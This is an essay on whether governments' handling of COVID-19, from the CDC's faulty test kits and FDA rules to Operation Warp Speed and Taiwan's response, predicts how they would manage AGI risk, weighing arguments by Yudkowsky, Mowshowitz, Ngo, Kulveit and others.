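# Whether COVID-19 showed that governments would fail to manage AGI risk

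## The pandemic failures that Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz pointed to

Since 2020, people who worry about advanced AI have argued over whether the response to COVID-19 predicts how governments would deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all human intellectual work. AGI risk is the risk that such systems cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, for instance by escaping human control. Many who expect governments to fail at managing that risk treat the pandemic as their best recent evidence.

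Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz did much to spread this view. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, and has warned for about two decades that AGI could kill everyone. Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional card-game player, published long weekly analyses of the pandemic in 2020 and 2021 and later did the same for AI. He made most of the detailed case against governments, and Yudkowsky drew the lesson for AI, notably in a 2021 debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

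A slow takeoff is a path to AGI in which society sees large effects of AI for years before the most powerful systems exist. Optimists hope it would provide warning shots, which are harmful but survivable events that show a larger danger is real. Yudkowsky complains that even after a pandemic, governments did not ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more transmissible or more dangerous in order to study them.

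The pessimistic argument has three premises:

1. Governments handled COVID-19 badly.
2. AGI is at least as hard to handle as a pandemic.
3. A warning does not make governments do better.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. If governments handled COVID-19 tolerably well, the pandemic gives no reason for pessimism about AGI. If AGI is the easier problem, a government could fail at the pandemic and still manage AGI. And if governments learn from disasters, an early AI accident might prepare them for a worse one. The claim that governments handled COVID-19 badly is about institutional competence, the ability of governments and agencies to see a problem, choose a sensible response and carry it out in time. Official reviews have since examined much of the record, so the claim no longer has to rest on what angry observers wrote at the time.

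### The missing tests of February 2020

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, customarily develops the first test for a new disease and sends it to public health laboratories around the country. In January 2020 a CDC research laboratory with two or three scientists and a budget of $200,000 to $300,000 a year took on this job. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), the lead scientist told managers on 15 January that the work would take about 20 more people. About 13 came, some of them part-time, and colleagues remembered the lead scientist calling other parts of the agency to plead for help.

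The laboratory had no written procedures for making a test kit, so the lead scientist adapted the influenza laboratory's procedures along the way. The team also needed synthetic viral material to check the test against, but outside manufacturers could not supply any for at least two weeks. The team therefore pressed another CDC laboratory to make the material while it was also making the test's reagents. That laboratory normally avoided making both at once because one can contaminate the other. The CDC then shipped kits before it had finished quality control.

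Within days, some of the receiving laboratories reported that the kits failed their checks. BuzzFeed News reported that thousands of faulty tests had been sent to 48 public health laboratories. The CDC at first disclosed only contamination, but its scientists later found that the test also had a basic design flaw that produced false positives, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *CDC's early COVID-19 tests had design flaw, internal review shows*. The inspector general noted that the CDC's own laboratory was the only one in the country able to test patients' samples until the public laboratories could verify the kit. A working kit arrived in late February.

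A bad batch of CDC tests led to a national shortage because of Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. During a declared emergency, the FDA can grant emergency use authorization, which is permission to use a medical product before full approval. Hospital and university laboratories ordinarily run many tests of their own design without asking the FDA. After the health secretary declared an emergency on 4 February, the FDA expected them to obtain an authorization first, and only the CDC's test had one. The HHS Office of Inspector General found in *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) that many laboratories could not use that test for weeks while no alternative existed. FDA staff were slow to notice the problem, partly because they had little contact with the public laboratories trying to run the test. The FDA was under pressure in those weeks to let laboratories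 proceed without authorization, according to MedTech Dive's coverage of a separate Government Accountability Office review.

The FDA relented at the end of February. It told public laboratories to leave out the faulty reagents, according to Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies*. On 29 February it allowed qualified laboratories to start using tests they had validated themselves while they prepared their applications. By the end of May it had issued more than 100 authorizations for COVID-19 tests.

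Critics of the FDA tend to leave out the problems that came with its later speed. The inspector general found that lower standards of evidence, and policies that let some tests reach the market without review, put problematic tests into use and forced the FDA to act against them afterwards. The FDA therefore had a reason to be cautious, but its caution in February is much harder to defend, because the alternative to an imperfect test was then usually no test.

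### Masks and challenge trials

In February and March 2020 US officials told healthy people not to buy or wear masks, partly to keep supplies for hospitals. On 3 April the CDC reversed course and recommended cloth face coverings for the general public. Mowshowitz considered the original advice a plain lie and blamed it for later distrust. The advice can be read more charitably, since evidence on mask-wearing by the public was thin and scientists were only beginning to see how often people without symptoms spread the virus. But officials had mixed a claim about supply with a claim about whether masks work, and the reversal exposed this. In December 2020 Mowshowitz mocked the US Army for being proud that it took a cloth mask from first design to issue in under a year instead of the usual 18 to 24 months.

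The omission that bothered these critics most was the lack of human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment quickly. An ordinary trial has to wait until enough participants happen to catch the disease. Thousands of people volunteered in 2020, but Britain did not approve the first trial until February 2021, after regulators had authorized several vaccines. Opponents had two serious objections: doctors had no reliable rescue treatment, and results from healthy young volunteers would reveal little about protection in the old. Mowshowitz thought the volunteers' consent was enough to justify the trials. It is uncertain how much time a trial would have saved, so this is weaker evidence of government failure than the test kits, where nobody defends the outcome.

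### Britain's lost month

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, has given the fullest official verdict on delay. It heard 166 witnesses on how the UK's four governments made decisions, and *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) sums up their response as "too little, too late". Hallett found that all four failed to appreciate the scale of the threat in early 2020. Misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared made this worse. She called February "a lost month". Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, chaired none of the government's emergency meetings that month and that activity slowed over the school half-term holiday.

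The government issued advice on isolation and social distancing on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. Hallett concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that earlier restrictions might have made it shorter or even unnecessary. She estimated that a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England by 1 July by about 23,000, or 48%.

The 23,000 figure is less certain than it looked. In a February 2026 letter to the Inquiry, published as *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, Ed Humpherson, objected that the executive summary treated the reduction as something modelling had "established". He had also asked Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College epidemiologist whose evidence supplied the estimate, what the model had changed. Ferguson confirmed that it moved the voluntary measures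 of 16 March a week earlier too. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate for starting both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week sooner, but the summary attributed all of it to the lockdown order.

In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, conceded that "established" was too definitive. He stood by the finding on timing, which Humpherson had not challenged and which Hallett had based on all the evidence, not on one model. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reported stronger criticism of the 23,000 figure by the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson.

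The correction changes little for the pessimists, who hold that governments act late, because the model describes the harm done by a late start. It matters much more to anyone asking whether compulsion saved lives or whether earlier advice would have saved most of them.

Some critics think the British government erred in the other direction. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, argue that officials exaggerated the danger of the virus to the young and played down the harm done by the restrictions. They quote a recommendation from government advisers in March 2020 to raise "the perceived level of personal threat" among complacent people through emotional messaging. They also make a rough estimate of what the measures cost per year of life saved. About half a million deaths were predicted under minimal measures, and subtracting the deaths that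 occurred leaves about 300,000 people whom the measures might have saved. At ten years of life each, that is 3 million life-years. The measures cost £1 trillion in borrowing and lost output, which is over £300,000 per life-year, more than ten times the £30,000 that the National Health Service's cost-effectiveness body normally accepts for a treatment.

The trillion figure is the weak point, because frightened people would have stayed at home and spent less under any policy. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that some of the damage would have happened whatever the government did. Hallett rejected the claim that the lockdown of 23 March was wrong, because by then all four governments had clear advice that the alternative was an unacceptable loss of life. She agreed that none of them had properly examined what a lockdown would do to children and vulnerable people, and that none had a plan for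 ending it. It is consistent to criticise the governments both for doing too little in February and for giving the lockdown too little thought in March.

### "Sacrifices to the Gods"

Mowshowitz had been making both complaints since the first months of the pandemic, and he had a theory that connected them. Around the start of June 2020 he wrote that officials were mostly trying to avoid blame over the next week or two. He called their demands on the public "Sacrifices to the Gods". These are actions that require people to give up something real, aren't chosen for their physical benefit, and make whoever performs them harder to blame. People disinfected parcels and stood exactly six feet apart. Meanwhile, regulators held up tests, and governments spent trillions on economic relief but comparatively little on vaccines and testing.

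On this theory, a measure that efficiently solved the problem would be useless as a sacrifice, because it would no longer demonstrate piety. Mowshowitz thought this explained why official rules sorted activities into safe and unsafe, with little regard for the size of each risk. He wanted people to think in orders of magnitude and see that a long indoor conversation was far riskier than handling a pizza box. In the officials' defence, he said that most people cannot follow a nuanced rule, so a crude one may be the best available.

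Blame avoidance explains the FDA's behaviour fairly well. A regulator who authorizes a bad test can expect a hearing in Congress, while nobody can name the patients who died because a good test came three weeks late. Blame avoidance explains the CDC's failure much less well. The inspector general described an understaffed laboratory, under pressure to be quick, that cut corners on contamination and quality control. An official preoccupied with blame would have held the kits back. In Hallett's account of February 2020, the main problem was likewise false confidence. The theory is also hard to test. Some of Mowshowitz's readers objected that explanations from hidden motives can explain away any counterexample, and a wasteful precaution can equally come from ignorance or from a sincere wish to protect life at almost any price.

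### The critics' own record

Mowshowitz's forecasts are one test of whether outsiders saw the pandemic more clearly than governments, and his record was mixed. In a June 2020 post, he was early and right in saying that surfaces were mostly harmless, that being outdoors greatly reduced the risk and that even cloth masks helped. Official guidance later moved closer to his view on surfaces. But the same post also made serious errors. He noted that Georgia and Texas had reopened without a spike in cases, weeks before a large summer wave hit the South. He also thought that immunity in about a quarter of the population might be enough to stop the spread in most places, and credited partial herd immunity for New York's recovery. His own tables later showed weekly deaths in the Northeast rising from 612 in late October to 3,772 just before Christmas.

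Mowshowitz made his most prominent forecast that same Christmas week. England had reported a new variant, later named Alpha, which was about 65% more infectious according to early estimates. He reasoned that no Western country could tighten restrictions enough to offset that. Where the old strain was holding steady, the new one would double every week, so each case of it already in the United States would become about a million by mid-May. He gave a 70% chance that the variant was infectious enough to cause a large fourth American wave, probably peaking between March and May 2021.

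The surge Mowshowitz had forecast did not come. American COVID-19 deaths fell from 20,083 in the week to 3 February to 7,121 in the week to 17 March, and in the spring new cases ran at roughly a quarter of their winter level. In July 2021 Mowshowitz published a post-mortem on his forecast. Alpha was about 40% more infectious, not far above the 33% he had thought the country could absorb, and vaccination had gone faster than he assumed. He concluded that he should have given the surge a 40 to 50% chance.

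One failed prediction made with 70% confidence proves little, and Alpha did drive severe waves in Britain and parts of continental Europe. The direction of the error is more informative, because one of his two main mistakes was to expect the American government to distribute vaccines more slowly than it did. He had made a similar mistake in June 2020, when he predicted that there would be no vaccine within a few months because the authorities did not care enough to get one, but Americans were being vaccinated by mid-December.

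In the dispute over the AstraZeneca vaccine, Mowshowitz accused governments of stupidity but was himself wrong on a point of fact. In March 2021 Denmark, followed by much of Europe, suspended the vaccine after reports of blood clots. On 18 March Mowshowitz called this "ludicrously stupid several times over". He claimed that the vaccine did not cause clots. Vaccinated people, he argued, had no more of them than anyone else, and officials had searched through conditions and subgroups until something stood out. He also claimed that the clots would not matter even if they were real. If all 39 reported cases among 9.7 million doses were fatal and caused by the vaccine, that would be one death in about 250,000 doses, far below the danger from COVID-19.

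Shortly after he published, the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, reported in its preliminary findings that it saw no overall increase in clots. Among people under 50, however, it had counted 12 cases of a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain, when it would have expected 1.35. By April the agency had decided to list unusual clots with low platelets as a very rare side effect, as Geddes (2021) explains in *What is the blood clotting disorder the AstraZeneca vaccine has been linked to*. The first claim was therefore false, but the second held up for most people in most of Europe, and the agency continued to judge that the benefits outweighed the risk.

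Denmark may still have been right to suspend the AstraZeneca vaccine. In a later online argument about whether the pandemic showed that governments would fail on AI, one participant cited Danish officials' calculations, but admitted to not having checked them thoroughly. Denmark had few deaths, light restrictions and plenty of other vaccines on order. Mowshowitz had compared the AstraZeneca vaccine with no vaccine, but Denmark was choosing between this vaccine now and a different one somewhat later. In that case, it makes sense to wait whenever a person's risk from the clot exceeds their risk from COVID-19 during the delay. That could well have been true for a young Dane in the spring of 2021, but it was not true for a 70-year-old in a country with rising infections and few spare doses, so the wider European suspension looks much worse than the Danish one.

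An opponent in the same exchange was not persuaded, arguing that other countries had copied the suspension, that it had probably damaged trust in vaccines, and that it was a detail in any case. The opponent wrote that governments had failed on the things that mattered most, such as challenge trials and speeding up vaccine development and production. The second example was badly chosen, because governments, and the American government in particular, did best on vaccines.

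## Operation Warp Speed and the countries that responded well

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, is the best counterexample to the claim that governments handled the pandemic badly. The government announced it on 15 May 2020 (Government Accountability Office, *Operation Warp Speed*, 2021). The FDA authorized the first vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, 30 weeks later, on 11 December (FDA, 2020). Some accounts give ten months because they count from the start of work on the vaccines, which began before the programme did. A new vaccine usually takes ten years or more to develop.

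Optimists also point to countries that responded well from the start, especially Taiwan. If some governments handled the same virus competently, failure was not inevitable.

### How Warp Speed worked

Officials modelled Operation Warp Speed on the Manhattan Project, according to D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*. The health and defence departments ran it together. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GlaxoSmithKline, directed the science, and General Gustave Perna ran operations. They could make most decisions without asking permission, and a special contracting power let them bypass the usual procurement rules.

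Slaoui and Perna backed six vaccines of three types. Moderna and Pfizer used messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make a piece of the virus. Janssen and AstraZeneca used a harmless virus to carry similar instructions, and Novavax and Sanofi used proteins.

Backing a mix of vaccine technologies improves the chance that at least one vaccine works, because vaccines of the same type tend to fail together. If a government backed four candidates, each with an independent 28.8% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.288)⁴, or 74.3%. But three of the four candidates with the best individual chances in 2020 used inactivated virus, and all three would fail if that method did not work against COVID-19. In a model that D'Souza and colleagues cite, this shared risk lowers the probability to 63.1%. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA vaccine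 raises it to 65.8%, even though the mRNA vaccine had only a 21.6% chance on its own.

The programme also paid for manufacturing before anyone knew which vaccines worked. Companies normally wait for trial results before making a vaccine on a large scale, because most candidates fail. Warp Speed took over much of the financial risk of starting early, accepting that it might pay for useless doses in order to save months if a vaccine worked. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the expansion of factories, and the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians. GAO found that by December 2020 officials had also given vaccine makers priority on 18 supply contracts.

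The US government contributed much more to some vaccines than to others. Pfizer took no federal money for development. It had a contract to sell the government 100 million doses for nearly $2 billion if its vaccine worked, but it might well have finished at about the same time without the programme. Moderna, whose vaccine the FDA authorized a week after Pfizer's, had depended on federal scientists and federal money from the beginning.

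By the end of 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion. Most accounts put the final budget at $18 billion, though some officials say $26 to $30 billion. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021, but production fell behind, and companies had released only 63.7 million by the end of that month. D'Souza and colleagues cite a forecast that the pandemic would cost the United States $26 billion a day. At that rate, the programme still paid for itself if it ended the pandemic a day or two sooner.

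### How many lives the vaccines saved

In the United States, vaccines funded by Warp Speed prevented about 235,000 deaths in their first ten months, according to an estimate that D'Souza and colleagues cite. Worldwide estimates vary widely. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, simulated the epidemic in 185 countries with and without vaccines. They estimated that vaccines saved 14.4 million lives in the first year when they fitted the model to reported COVID-19 deaths, and 19.8 million when they fitted it to excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the normal number.

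In 2025 a team led by the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis estimated that COVID-19 vaccines saved 2.5 million lives from 2020 to 2024 (The Washington Times, 2025). About 90% of those saved were 60 or older. Stefania Boccia, the study's senior researcher, told HealthDay (2025) that the estimate was much more conservative than earlier ones but still showed an important benefit.

*Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) gives two main reasons why Watson's figures are higher than those of other global studies. Watson's model uses excess deaths, which include the many deaths that poor countries never recorded as COVID-19, and it also counts unvaccinated people who escaped infection because vaccines slowed the spread. But slower spread can explain only a small part of the gap with Ioannidis, because Watson and colleagues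 attribute 15.5 million of their 19.8 million averted deaths to the direct protection of vaccinated people.

The assumptions about a world without vaccines probably matter more. Watson and colleagues assumed that people and governments would have behaved as they did in 2021, when many countries were relaxing restrictions because of vaccination. With no vaccine and rising deaths, people would have stayed at home more and governments would have reimposed restrictions, so their estimate of 19.8 million is probably too high. Ioannidis's team combined estimates of infections, fatality rates and vaccine effectiveness for each age group instead of simulating an epidemic, and Ioannidis's fatality rates are lower than those of most other researchers.

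The vaccines look like a good investment even on the lowest estimate. Benjamin and colleagues put the worldwide cost of developing and delivering them through 2021 at $79.4 billion. Ioannidis's team estimated that they saved 14.8 million years of life, or about $5,400 per year of life. Including the cost of doses given after 2021 would raise that figure, but it would remain far below the £300,000 that Wood and colleagues estimated for Britain's restrictions.

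None of the worldwide figures measures the effect of Warp Speed itself. In *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccines Under Operation Warp Speed*, Victor Dzau, president of the National Academy of Medicine, cites both Watson and Ioannidis as evidence that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines saved millions of lives. But both estimates include other vaccines, some of which were developed and produced without the American government's help. The programme deserves credit for the months it saved and the extra doses it produced, but nobody knows precisely how many lives these saved.

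### Did regulators set the pace?

Critics reply that scientists designed the vaccines within days in January 2020, and that regulation determined how long the rest took. The harshest critics think everyone who wanted a vaccine could have had one by July or August if governments had offered high prices and removed the legal barriers. On this view, Warp Speed mostly helped companies get past obstacles the government had created.

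This reply underrates how little anyone knew in January 2020. The German company CureVac also designed an mRNA vaccine early that year, and its large trial later found the vaccine less than 50% effective. Pfizer's vaccine was 95% effective, but the company could show this only once enough participants had fallen ill. The FDA based the figure on 170 cases among about 36,500 people, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. A challenge trial might have given an answer sooner, but factories could not have made hundreds of millions of doses by August 2020, given how far behind they were even in January 2021.

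The economist Alex Tabarrok, a longtime critic of the FDA, makes the narrower and harder-to-answer complaint that the US vaccinated nursing home residents too late. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Lessons from the pandemic* (2022), he said that Moderna had millions of doses in storage while it waited for authorization. About 30% of deaths before the vaccines arrived were in nursing homes, which had only about a million residents. Tabarrok calculated that vaccinating the residents ten weeks earlier, before the trials had finished, would have saved 40,000 lives, and that starting five weeks earlier, which he thought possible by trimming delays, would have saved about 14,000.

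Some of the delay came at the FDA, which took three weeks to authorize Pfizer's vaccine after the company applied and acted one day after its advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour (Mezher, 2020, *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use*). Britain had started vaccinating three days before the authorization. FDA scientists spent the time checking the evidence, but Tabarrok saw no reason to wait weeks for the advisers' meeting when everyone knew the data were coming.

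Like Mowshowitz, Tabarrok thinks that fear of blame normally makes officials too cautious, and he says that patients who die waiting for a good drug end up in an "invisible graveyard". But he gives the FDA credit for Warp Speed, when he said it "really did break the rules" by letting companies run all three phases of testing at the same time. This is somewhat exaggerated. GAO found that development had mostly followed traditional practices on a compressed timetable, and that every company had tested its vaccine on a small group before starting a large trial. The FDA kept most of the usual steps but let them overlap, and the government's willingness to pay for failures was probably a bigger departure from normal practice.

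The programme's implications for how we judge governments depend on how much of its success came from suspending the normal rules. On the optimistic reading, the government was already capable, and officials needed only money, authority and a clear goal. On Tabarrok's reading, the government succeeded because it stopped behaving as it usually does, so a future success depends on someone deciding to make another exception. The harshest critics would credit the government with little more than the ability to stop obstructing the work. Later events favour Tabarrok's reading. D'Souza and colleagues report that Slaoui left in February 2021 and the programme soon turned back into an ordinary bureaucracy that was slow to respond to new variants.

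Even the least favorable of these readings poses a problem for the pessimists, because government failure in the pandemic was common but not uniform, even within one agency. The FDA's rules helped keep working tests out of hospitals in February 2020, but the agency authorized a vaccine in record time that December.

### Taiwan, SARS and trust

Governments also handled the pandemic very differently. In 2022 Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague who had seen some governments' pandemic decisions from the inside, argued that this variation should make people less confident that governments will fail on AI. He wrote that early responses ranged from "highly incompetent" in the United States to "quite competent" in Taiwan, and that Australia, Czechia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland had mostly done sensible things early. He guessed that a good early response was only one or two standard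 deviations better than the median, which would make it unusual but achievable.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, replied that the good responses might have depended on experience with SARS, a related and deadlier virus that spread in 2003. No government will have comparable experience with AGI, so if experience with SARS explains most of the successes, they offer little hope. Dai also thought AGI would be a harder problem than COVID-19.

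Kulveit accepted that SARS had helped but listed four other causes: a good adviser whom politicians listened to when they panicked, trust in institutions, technological capacity, and a government able to do many things quickly. He thought the advice and technology could be better for AI than they had been for COVID-19. He also observed that the typical government copies others in a new crisis. That can help if the first government to act chooses well, but governments also copy bad decisions, as they did when the AstraZeneca vaccine suspensions spread.

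Taiwan's record fits Dai's explanation. It had 346 SARS cases in 2003 and afterwards built a command centre for epidemics. It began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and had seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. Vietnam had also dealt with SARS. But New Zealand, Australia and Iceland had hardly any experience of it. Canada, where SARS killed 44 people, lost more than 15,000 to COVID-19 in 2020.

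Geography is another possible explanation, since Taiwan, New Zealand, Australia and Iceland are all islands. Being an island made closing the border easier, but a government still had to decide to close it, and Britain is an island too.

Czechia, the most awkward of Kulveit's examples, required masks early and had few deaths in the first wave, but by spring 2021 it had one of the highest death rates in the world. Kulveit had limited his claim to early responses and acknowledged that many of these countries made serious mistakes later. Czechia's record is therefore consistent with his claim but makes it less reassuring, because a government managing AGI risk would have to keep making good decisions for years.

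Australia did better for longer. By mid-2022 it had 364 COVID-19 deaths per million people, compared with 3,015 in the United States. Some participants in the same discussion thought that its lockdowns and closed border had done more harm than good. Others, including people who had lived there, replied that most Australians had enjoyed nearly two years of fairly normal life.

Studies of many countries offer a better test than a handful of examples. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022 and found that scores for pandemic preparedness did not predict infection rates or the share of infected people who died. In 2019, the Global Health Security Index, the best-known preparedness ranking, had placed the United States first, Britain second and New Zealand 35th.

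Countries where people trusted the government, and especially where they trusted one another, had fewer infections. Researchers estimated that the world would have had about 13% fewer infections if every country had at least matched Denmark's level of trust in government, and about 40% fewer if every country had at least matched its level of trust between people. Both figures assume that trust itself caused the difference, which a comparison between countries cannot establish. Countries with more trust also had higher vaccination rates when they had enough doses. Brink Lindsey, who interviewed Tabarrok for the Niskanen Center, was living in Thailand and saw no vaccine hesitancy there. In August 2021, 5% of Thais had received two doses, compared with half of Americans, but Thailand had overtaken the United States by early December.

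The preparedness rankings may be more useful than the *Lancet* study suggests. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues used excess deaths instead of reported ones and adjusted for the age of each population. They found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index had lower death rates. Some of the researchers had helped to produce the index, but their adjustments are reasonable because well-prepared countries tend to have older populations and to record more of their deaths.

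Kulveit was right that failure was not inevitable, but Dai was also right to ask what the successes depended on, although experience with SARS is only part of the answer. Most of the variation in infection rates in the *Lancet* study remained unexplained, so low infection rates alone do not prove that a government was competent. The evidence that trust helped is mixed news for AI, since a government cannot create trust quickly once a crisis has begun.

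### From vaccines to AI

Britain has gone furthest in applying the vaccine lesson to AI. In April 2020 Boris Johnson's government, which had been slow to respond in February, moved responsibility for vaccines out of the health department's usual processes and into a new Vaccine Taskforce. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, has said that the taskforce's head, the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, needed the power to spend money without the health secretary's approval. The taskforce bought several vaccines early, and Britain became the first country to use the Pfizer vaccine outside a trial.

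In April 2023 the UK government announced a £100 million taskforce for advanced AI, which it said it had modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, led it and reported directly to the prime minister. A commenter in the forum discussion *What should I ask Ezra Klein about AI policy proposals?* described the taskforce as a "startup government" that bypassed the traditional bureaucracy and recruited through Google Docs, and wondered whether this was useful or just hype.

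The taskforce has at least lasted longer than Warp Speed. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and it tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. But the government copied the Vaccine Taskforce's way of working for a different job. Hogarth's team examined products that companies wanted to release, whereas Bingham's had bought a product that companies wanted to sell. The government did not give the institute the power to stop a release.

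In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye argued mainly for faster AI development. He wanted the US government to help companies build an automated AI researcher that could compress ten years of progress into one, and was certain that this would take only a year with the right coordination. His plan included protection against foreign spies but no programme for keeping such a system under human control.

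D'Souza and colleagues would reserve Warp Speed programmes for technology that the market will not supply in time. Faster AI is a poor candidate, because companies already spend enormous sums on making AI more capable. AI safety is a better one, because much of the harm from an unsafe system would fall on people other than its maker.

AI safety does worse on another of their criteria, a well-defined technological goal. Warp Speed's managers could tell companies in advance what a successful vaccine had to do in a trial. Researchers have no agreed test for whether an AI system much more capable than people will remain under control. The basic science may not be ready either. Robertson (2023), in *The COVID Emergency is Almost Over*, advises against copying the whole programme unless the fundamental research already exists, as it did for mRNA vaccines by 2020. He suggests governments can still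 borrow individual parts, such as backing several approaches at once, which would suit AI safety because researchers do not yet know which methods will work.

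## What a pandemic response can and cannot predict about AGI

How governments handled the pandemic is evidence about how they would handle AGI only if the two problems require similar abilities, and pessimists usually add that AGI will require more of those abilities. In a long written debate about AGI in September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky largely agreed about what governments had done in the pandemic but disagreed about which general rule it illustrated.

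### The rules that Yudkowsky and Ngo proposed

Yudkowsky was reluctant to forecast in detail how governments would respond to AI. The best case he could point to was the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union to avoid nuclear war, which included a direct line between their leaders, and he doubted that governments could manage as much today. His leading guess was that they would not react in advance at all, and would prepare for AGI about as well as they had prepared for the 2007 mortgage crisis before anyone defaulted. He thought this was more than 50% likely for any single government, such as the American or the British.

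He also considered what would happen if governments did react. He asked what rule of thumb would have let anyone predict that the FDA would respond to a pandemic by stopping hospitals from using their own tests. The best he had found was that a government will do "exactly the wrong thing, in some unpredictable specific way".

Ngo proposed a different rule, that governments will restrict new technologies at colossal expense even when the risk of a large harm is small. If this held for AI, it would be good news for safety. Yudkowsky called the rule absurdly optimistic because it described a massive failure so abstractly that it seemed to imply governments would respond correctly next time. Ngo answered that he was only showing that Yudkowsky had picked the pessimistic interpretation, not predicting a correct response.

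Yudkowsky then gave two counterexamples to Ngo's rule. The tests that the FDA kept hospitals from using were well established, not a new technology. And governments had not agreed on a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, as they would have if they readily restricted dangerous technology. Ngo asked what could have led anyone to predict that many countries would impose lockdowns of unprecedented severity. Yudkowsky admitted he had not foreseen them: "I didn't even realize that was an option!"

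Ngo's rule describes medical regulators well. They held up challenge trials for most of a year, and much of Europe suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over a very rare side effect. But the rule describes lockdowns badly, since a lockdown restricts ordinary life and the risk in March 2020 was not small. Lockdowns show that governments will do enormous damage to their own economies once they see a danger close up. Ngo later cited nuclear power, genetic engineering and geoengineering as other technologies that public opposition had held back. He granted that if the opposition were even roughly rational, gain-of-function research would have been one of its main targets. His rule therefore predicts resistance to new technology, but not that the resistance will target the most dangerous kinds.

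Yudkowsky's rule fits the failure of COVID-19 testing, but it doesn't specify what mistake a government will make, so almost any mistake confirms it. It does rule out a government doing roughly the right thing, but the American government did that a few months later with Operation Warp Speed.

His guess that governments would not react in advance is easier to check. He allowed that two governments might arrange a talk between cabinet officials. In November 2023, Britain hosted representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, at a summit on the risks of advanced AI. This was more than he expected, though perhaps not by much by his own standard of how governments prepared for pandemics before 2020, since that preparation also included many meetings.

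### Late but strong reactions

Many people who followed the virus closely also failed to foresee the lockdowns. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a forum post from June 2020, collects their forecasts. (X-risks, or existential risks, could end humanity or permanently ruin its future.) On 1 March 2020 Wei Dai expected the virus to infect half the world and kill between 190 and 760 million people. On 19 March the economist Robin Hanson warned governments not to expect much from copying a few features of China's policy, but within two months New Zealand and Germany had suppressed their first waves by doing roughly that. Behavioural scientists advising the British government were nearly certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown, but most people did.

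The post concludes that planning was as weak as pessimists had expected, but the late reaction was much stronger. Even without a coordinated policy, people became more careful when cases rose and less careful when they fell, which kept the average number of people infected by each case close to one. Government lockdowns lowered that number further, to between 0.6 and 0.8 in Europe and to 0.4 in Wuhan.

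Whether a late reaction is enough depends on the threat. Without precautions, each person with COVID-19 infected three or four others. The post argues that the same reaction would have worked perfectly if that number had been 1.5 to 2, and would have been hopeless if it had been 8. It describes a similar scenario for AI, in which most people ignore the warnings for a couple of years and learn little from smaller disasters, until attitudes change suddenly and governments ban or restrict AI development, either just in time or just too late.

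One reader objected that the late reaction worked only because staying at home also protected the person who stayed. This would explain why governments did so little in January and February, when few people felt in danger. The objection seriously weakens the comparison with AI, because a company that stops its own work gains no protection from what its competitors build. Another reader expected a late ban to become ineffective within several years, as researchers learned to get more out of the same computing power.

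If governments react late, much depends on which measures they have ready. In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, Mowshowitz said that in a crisis "you do very blunt things that are already on the table". He therefore wanted campaigners to work out how to pause AI development long before any government would agree to it. He did not think a government could suddenly launch a huge research programme to make AI safe, because the people and the ideas would be missing. His example was fiscal stimulus, and he did not tie the argument to the pandemic.

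The pandemic supports him only in part. Lockdowns were blunt, but they were hardly a ready option, since most of Europe considered them infeasible in early March 2020. Operation Warp Speed was far from blunt, though the mRNA research behind it already existed.

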